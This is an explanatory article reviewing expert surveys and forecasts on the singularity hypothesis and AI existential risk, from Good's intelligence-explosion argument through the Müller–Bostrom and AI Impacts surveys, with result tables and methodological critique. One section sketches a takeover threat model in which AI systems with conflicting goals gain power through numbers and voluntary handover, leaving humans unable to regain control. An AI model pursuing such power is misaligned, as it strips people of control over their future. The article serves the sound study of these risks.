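# Expert surveys and assessments of the singularity and of existential risk from AI

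## The two claims and what it means to assess them

Since at least the 1960s, people have argued about two claims on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems will improve AI so fast that machine intelligence soon far exceeds human intelligence. The existential risk claim is that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, or permanently and severely reduce its control over its future.

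Nobody can test either claim in a laboratory, so the available assessments are surveys of researchers, forecasting contests, philosophical arguments, economic models, and reviews of all these. Careful people doing this work have reached probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The gap comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people answering different questions.

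### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the singularity hypothesis comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The rest takes four steps:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any person is.
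3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine. Since it designs better than they do, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position as its maker, and so is the one after that.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He left the third step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers added that each machine must actually do what it is capable of, which a war or a ban could prevent.

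The four steps don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent more capable, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is then better than its maker, but capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Much of the later dispute is about whether the improvements shrink like this.

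Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the famous passage stops just before this proviso, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. So the idea came with a worry about control from the start. Good was not a pessimist, though, and the abstract of his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

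### What people mean by "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, revived the term in 1983 and made it influential with his 1993 essay. He meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, through AI or other routes such as brain-computer interfaces, after which existing models of the world stop working. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. In the first chapter, available at The Kurzweil Library, he defines it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, without mentioning machines that design better machines.

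In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were muddling three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). Modest versions of these views support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Someone who extrapolates a smooth curve of computing power to 2099 cannot also hold that nobody can predict anything past the first smarter-than-human mind, or that such minds would make progress depart from that curve.

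Chalmers sorts the meanings of "singularity" by strength. In a loose sense, the word covers any ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose computer designers are AI programs running on the computers they design, and they double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, but the physical limits may lie far above human ability. His core sense, the one that matters for the hypothesis, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence become infinite.

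The loose sense is widely used. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported Silicon Valley leaders describing a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up with it. Someone could accept both claims and still reject the singularity hypothesis.

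The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, gives a precise statement of it in three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), a sustained period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that with exponential growth of 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates have in mind faster growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

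### AGI and superintelligence

Forecasters usually need a milestone on the way to these outcomes, and the common one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. More precise definitions vary. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions going back to Mark Gubrud's from 1997, which required a system usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, and proposes checking it with the kind of tests psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes the objection that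 his definition leaves out physical tasks such as getting around.

Different definitions of "AGI" describe different events, perhaps many years apart. An AI could pass a battery of psychological tests long before one could run a factory, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

Bostrom's usual definition of superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Burden et al. (2023) trace this definition through the history of the field in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

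### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known definition of existential risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could end Earth's intelligent life prematurely or permanently ruin that life's chances of developing well. Besides extinction, this includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates forever, reaches a high level of technology in an irreparably bad form, or reaches it in a good form and then ruins what it had.

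Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of existential catastrophes without extinction. In one, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who live afterwards have bad lives. In another, a nuclear war leaves survivors at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that a slide into permanent dystopia might even happen with little or no bloodshed.

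A disaster can be enormous without being existential. Bostrom observes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population over the last century. He also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. He reasoned that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. On this view, a disaster caused by AI that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered.

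Studies of AI mostly use a narrower wording: human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control. This fits the philosophers' definition well except in the case where conscious machines replace people and go on to flourish. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, because the new species might have everything that made humans matter. But anyone answering a survey question about human extinction would have to count it as extinction.

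### Slow disasters and fast successes

AI could cause an existential catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. AI might take forty years to reach the level of a capable office worker and never get far past it. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be billions of these workers, and companies, ministries and armies might hand them more decisions every year because they are useful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini list both large numbers and voluntary handover as ways for AI systems to gain power without superintelligence. If the systems' goals conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to take the power back, which would be an existential catastrophe.

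Suppose the explosion does happen, over two years, and the resulting systems reliably do what people want. The singularity hypothesis would then be true, but the catastrophe would not occur. Chalmers's list of possible benefits starts with cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, while his list of dangers starts with an end to the human race.

The two claims are still related. Bales and colleagues describe two ways they could be connected. AI systems with bad goals might start improving themselves to achieve those goals, or people might start the process and end up with very capable systems that have the wrong goals. A fast intelligence explosion would also leave less time to notice and fix mistakes, so evidence for an explosion should usually raise estimates of the risk. But refuting Good's argument would not show that AI is safe, and an explosion could be likely without disaster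 being likely.

### Probabilities for something that has never happened

The probabilities in this debate are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An insurer who gives a driver a 2 percent chance of a crash this year has counted crashes among thousands of similar drivers. Forecasters of existential catastrophe have no past cases to count because none has ever happened, and nobody would survive human extinction to record it.

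A record of survival helps us assess the risk from some dangers, but we have no such record with new technologies. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks it unlikely that one of them will cause human extinction in the next hundred.

Some estimates are still better than others. A person's credences should be consistent with one another. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 20 percent and existential catastrophe 10 percent has made a mistake, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Researchers can also check a forecaster's record on other questions to see whether things they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. It is much less clear whether skill at forecasting next year's elections carries over to forecasting existential catastrophe.

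Greaves distinguishes a person's actual credence in a claim from the claim's evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports it, whatever anyone believes. Surveys collect credences, but their readers mostly want to know the evidential probability. The two can differ even when a thousand researchers agree, because the researchers may all have made the same mistake.

Very small numbers call for extra suspicion. Suppose an argument puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if it does. The flaw alone then contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 500 in a million, which swamps the original figure. (The numbers are invented; the point is Bostrom's.)

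The assessments come in five main kinds. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and report the spread of answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to be accurate, and often debate and revise their forecasts. A philosophical argument breaks a claim into premises, so that doubters can identify which one they reject. In an economic model, economists write equations for the feedback from better AI to faster research and work out the conditions for runaway growth. In a literature review, researchers gather the other kinds of work and judge what conclusions they support.

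### When two estimates can be compared

Before setting two estimates side by side, four things about them have to match: the outcome, the deadline, the condition, and the people asked.

Similar risk estimates can differ in what they cover. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the issue. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent, as Bales and colleagues report. Carlsmith's estimate is more pessimistic, because Bostrom's range covers every cause, including engineered diseases, and a period thirty years longer. If the risk from AI alone is more than 10 percent by 2070, the total for the century must be higher still.

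Experts who agree about the risk can still give very different probabilities if they are asked about different deadlines. For example, a steady risk of 0.2 percent a year comes to about 5 percent over 25 years and 14 percent over 75.

Conditions cause more trouble because people tend to leave them out when they repeat a number. Someone might think that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2070, and that catastrophe has a 20 percent chance if it does. If they see almost no danger otherwise, their overall credence in catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10 percent. A newspaper could accurately report either 10 percent or 20 percent as this person's estimate, provided that it stated the condition with the 20 percent.

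Survey results also depend on who is asked. Bostrom's "those who have examined the issue" are a self-selected group. People who think a danger is negligible rarely spend years examining it, so a poll of those who did will probably skew high. Surveys of a whole profession can have a milder form of this problem, called participation bias, if researchers with strong views about AI risk are more likely than their colleagues to respond.

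## The first expert surveys, 1972 to 2013

The oldest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie (1973) reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field, and they estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Nobody chose five years and one person chose ten. Seventeen chose twenty, 19 chose fifty, and 25 chose more than fifty. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint these numbers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts.)

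The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, although early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism. The survey offered only coarse choices, so some respondents who expected 35 years may have rounded up to fifty.

The poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Nobody gave a probability, so people could have used different words for the same level of risk. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, notes on its *Michie Survey* page that Michie's article gives little detail about how the poll worked, and that he may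 not have run it himself. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts yet, and that all anyone could do was record samples of opinion.

Michie still took the social questions seriously. In June 1972 he and nine others, almost all of them AI researchers, met on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found that Michie's reading for the meeting included the paper on ultraintelligent machines by Good, a close friend from their wartime work at Bletchley Park. Michie's article describes a more mundane danger than Good's, that city dwellers might come to depend for power, policing and banking on computer networks they could no longer fully understand or control. Powell argues that the group then put off dealing with such risks to a future when machines would be more capable.

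More than thirty years passed before the next surveys on human-level AI. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of the field, polled the audience with wireless voting devices. Of 123 people, 41 percent said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said that machines would never do so. In later surveys from this period, a much smaller share answered "never". The wording probably explains some of the difference, since simulating "every aspect" of human intelligence is much harder than doing most jobs.

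### Two meetings in early 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, held a panel to discuss these questions. Its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. They corresponded for several months and then met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009.

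One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the long-term fears. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup wanted to explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely, and it wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems.

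This is the clearest collective judgement against the singularity hypothesis from the period, and the panelists had excellent credentials. But it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the interim report contains no probabilities, no count of dissenters, and none of the reasoning behind the skepticism. Some panelists also thought that "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition, so it is unclear exactly what the panel judged unlikely.

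In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the outside warnings too alarmist. Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the origins of that standing study to the panel.

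In March 2009, within weeks of the Asilomar meeting, people trying to build AGI met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 of them. Seventeen were actively doing AI research, and the sample included six PhD students and a patent attorney. The questions covered four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), doing third-grade schoolwork, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

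The median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The 50 percent dates were 2030 for passing third grade and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Respondents disagreed strongly, even about the order of the milestones. One thought a Nobel-level machine would be easier to build than one that passes the Turing test, because the second machine would have to hide how much smarter it was than a person.

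The respondents estimated the chance of a negative outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the US military, or a private company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 put the chance above 60 percent in all three cases. Some respondents worried about the AI itself and others about the people controlling it, so identical answers could refer to different dangers.

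Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe, and that people should take the possibility seriously. Twenty-one people are enough to support that conclusion, which only requires that some informed researchers hold the view, but not to show how common the view was in AI as a whole. People who attend a conference on building AGI mostly think it can be built, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this sort of selection makes AI experts' dates too early, apparently by decades.

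### Oxford conference polls

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, also polled the audiences at its conferences. At a 2008 meeting on global catastrophic risks, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked attendees for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19 percent for extinction from all causes.

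The median chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people was also 5 percent. For nuclear war, the medians were 10 percent for at least a billion deaths and 1 percent for extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the published medians are too high.

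The institute ran its next poll at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41 percent. It defines human-level machine intelligence as intelligence that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that take scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, the median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2150. The middle half of the answers for the 50 percent date ran from 2040 to 2080.

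Respondents also divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most of the weight went to the two extremes. Many individuals put a lot of weight on both, so the pattern did not come only from a split between optimists and pessimists.

The form also asked whether IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance, and it won. One event isn't enough to judge whether a group forecasts well, and this one has little to do with predicting the year 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of "an already self-selected group", and added that some attendees had come in parties that probably shared opinions. A survey of ten colleagues who agree because they have discussed the question for years provides less information than a survey of ten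 strangers.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to do better in 2012 and 2013, by asking the same questions of four groups, about 550 people altogether:

- attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized and where many were critical of big claims about AI
- attendees of two AGI conferences held in Oxford in December 2012
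- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They wanted a test of behavior, and they avoided terms like "AGI" and "singularity" because those might make the survey look like the work of one camp. They later conceded that "most" was vague, since it could mean most professions or the professions of most workers. Their definition is easier to meet than Sandberg and Bostrom's "virtually all cognitive tasks", and much easier than the one in the later, larger AI Impacts surveys.

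Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They then estimated the chance that, once it existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. They also divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity if high-level machine intelligence existed, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

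| Group | Replies | Years for 10 / 50 / 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 10% / 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 15% / 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 5% / 55% | 13% | 6% |
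| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 5% / 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 10% / 75% | 13% | 18% |

The years and the superintelligence figures are medians, and the last two columns are averages. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the average was 2081 because a few people chose years many centuries away (the form allowed anything up to the year 5000). Another 28 people answered that the chance would never reach 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left them out when calculating the dates, so the median of 2075 for a 90 percent chance is somewhat too early to represent all respondents.

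The four groups gave surprisingly similar dates. The AGI enthusiasts' date was only ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' at the 50 percent level, and five years earlier at 90 percent. They disagreed much more about what would come next. The AGI group was nearly sure that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, while the most-cited authors thought this about as likely as not.

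The two-year question comes closest to the singularity hypothesis, and all four groups thought such a fast transition unlikely. Müller and Bostrom interpreted the answers as giving a low probability to a "fast takeoff". The thirty-year figure is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may appear, because human researchers might get from human-level machines to far better ones in thirty years without a feedback loop, and the survey did not require respondents to say how the transition would happen.

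Overall, respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 31 percent, including 18 percent for existential catastrophe. People have often misread the 18 percent figure. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) reported it as a share of experts, but it is an average probability. The average would be the same if every respondent had answered 18 percent, or if 18 percent of them had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had seen no risk. The figure is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving, and it sets no date by which the catastrophe would happen.

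A yes-or-no question can make a similar group seem much more optimistic. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a two-question email poll of 60 people from the 2011 AGI conference, in which about 85 percent thought AGI would benefit humankind. That result is compatible with the AGI group's 24 percent estimate for catastrophe a year later, since someone can expect a good outcome and still see a one-in-four chance of a terrible one.

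The overall figures also depend heavily on the mix of groups. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted. Weighted by the number of replies, the average for existential catastrophe was about 22 percent among the conference groups and about 7 percent in the other two. The overall median of 2040 matches the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or later. If the Greek researchers had replied at the AGI group's rate and given the same answers as those who did reply, the overall average for existential catastrophe would have been noticeably lower and the median date later.

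Müller and Bostrom describe the split over outcomes as between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. Those labels don't fit well, because they also say that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work. Interest in the long-term future of AI seems a likelier explanation. That interest might have made people better informed about the risk, or worry about the risk might have drawn them to the subject, and the survey can't show which.

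### The people who didn't answer

Some people refused on principle to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. If many others didn't respond for the same reason, the published dates are too early.

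To check this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the third expected it later than the median but earlier than the average. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that three people were too few to judge with confidence. The check also shared the survey's weakness, because the 25 who still did not respond may have been the ones most like Dreyfus.

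Nonresponse could affect the risk figures even more. Of the 100 most-cited authors, the 29 who replied put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 percent on average. If the other 71 had all answered zero, the average for the full hundred would have been about 2 percent. That assumption is extreme, but the data don't rule it out. Small samples also make the averages noisy. Among the 26 Greek respondents, one person switching from 0 to 100 percent would have raised the group's average by almost four percentage points.

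Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. They still thought the results justified studying the risks of superintelligence before it was too late. Their conclusion holds even for the group with the lowest estimate, because a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe would be an enormous risk.

Bostrom used the results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel, objected to the book's reliance on such surveys. In 2016 Etzioni asked AAAI Fellows, distinguished researchers honored by the association, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people replied, or 41 percent of those asked. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent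 expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never arrive.

Most of these results agree with the earlier survey, although Etzioni presented them as a refutation. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey had given 2050 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence, with an even chance of superintelligence in the thirty years after that, so they would have given roughly the same answer, "more than 25 years". The main difference is that a quarter of Etzioni's respondents said never. Respondents who thought superintelligence was distant could still be worried about it. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he and Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

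## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a survey of AI researchers that was larger than Etzioni's poll of the same year. She repeated her survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. The 2023 results were the source of the January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the fullest account. It came out in October 2025, but its newest answers date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released an earlier preprint under the same title. The 2024 survey is more recent, but Grace's *FAQ* on the methodology, which AI Impacts posted on October 31, 2025, still listed that survey's results as "coming soon".

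### Who took part

The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For 2023, Grace's team added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these people, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17 percent.

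The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not influence whether they took part.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so some questions have only about 300 answers even in 2023. Random assignment also let the team word the same question differently for different people and compare the results.

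### When AI will outperform people

The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which would be reached when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. Grace's team asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also asked them to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science.

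Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted each respondent's answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters that rises from zero today towards 100 percent in the distant future. They then averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50 percent. The average can differ from every respondent's view. For example, if one person's curve is at 90 percent in 2047 and another's is at 10 percent, their average is 50 percent.

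Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task (HLMI), 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

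The 2023 dates for tasks and occupations, based on 1,714 and 774 answers respectively, are 69 years apart at the 50 percent level. This gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues undisrupted, so some people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans. Before giving a forecast, the occupation group also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated (the largest category of answers was "Computer and Mathematical"). Thinking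 about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. If the two questions do describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content.

A second framing effect comes from how the survey asked about each milestone. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others gave the chance within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. In the first group, the median respondent put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away. In the second, the median answer was a 30 percent chance within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. After curve fitting, the 50 percent date is 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Nobody knows which format is more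 accurate, so Grace's team weighted them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between the two.

The team also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level ability since they joined it and extending that progress in a straight line. At that rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations, but an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before AI as a whole does.

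Adamczewski prefers to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pool the answers. He also takes the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean, though he has little confidence that this is better. The pooled forecast gives full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The individual curves vary widely, with the middle half ranging from 1 percent to 60 percent for 2048.

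Papers that cite the preprint often leave out the later date, the one for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 of them and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The choice of curve hardly affects the overall forecast. A gamma distribution often can't pass through all three of a person's points, and some of the fits are terrible, but Adamczewski got almost the same forecast with curves that fit exactly.

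Comparisons between years are more reliable than the dates themselves, because any bias from the wording should be about the same each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, moved only one year earlier on average. The 2023 respondents still overestimated how long some hard tasks would take. They predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but AI did it about two decades sooner.

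### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

All three surveys included questions about what would follow HLMI. One question presented a version of Good's argument. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five probability bands.

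For the other two questions, respondents gave the probability of an explosive improvement in technology worldwide and the probability of AI vastly better than humans in every profession, each within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The table gives the median answers, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Claim | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
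| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

The even chance respondents gave the argument is the hardest of these results to interpret as evidence for the singularity hypothesis, because the argument concludes only that the feedback loop *could* speed up progress tenfold. Someone might agree with that and still think it probably won't happen. The two-year questions are a better test, since a change that fast would almost have to come from AI improving AI. The median answers to those questions are only 10 and 20 percent. The thirty-year answers are weaker evidence of a feedback loop, as in Müller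 and Bostrom's survey.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. That seems right, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a rapid change is a lot.

These answers have changed surprisingly little. Between 2016 and 2023, language models went from a specialist topic to a product used worldwide, and the forecast date for HLMI came forward by 14 years, but only one of the five medians changed. Perhaps researchers think that progress towards human-level AI is no evidence about what comes afterwards. Or perhaps many of them have no settled view and give the same round numbers whenever someone asks.

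### The extinction questions

Almost all respondents answered two questions about catastrophe. In the first, they assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person received one of three versions of the second question. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the deadline.

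| Wording | 2022: answers / median / mean | 2023: answers / median / mean | Answered 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's overall impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 / 5% / 14% | 2,704 / 5% / 9% | 38% |
| "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 / 5% / 15.7% | 1,321 / 5% / 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 162 / 10% / 20.5% | 661 / 10% / 19.4% | 51% |
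| "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years" | not included | 655 / 5% / 14.4% | 41% |

In 2016 only the overall-impact question was included, and its median was also 5 percent.

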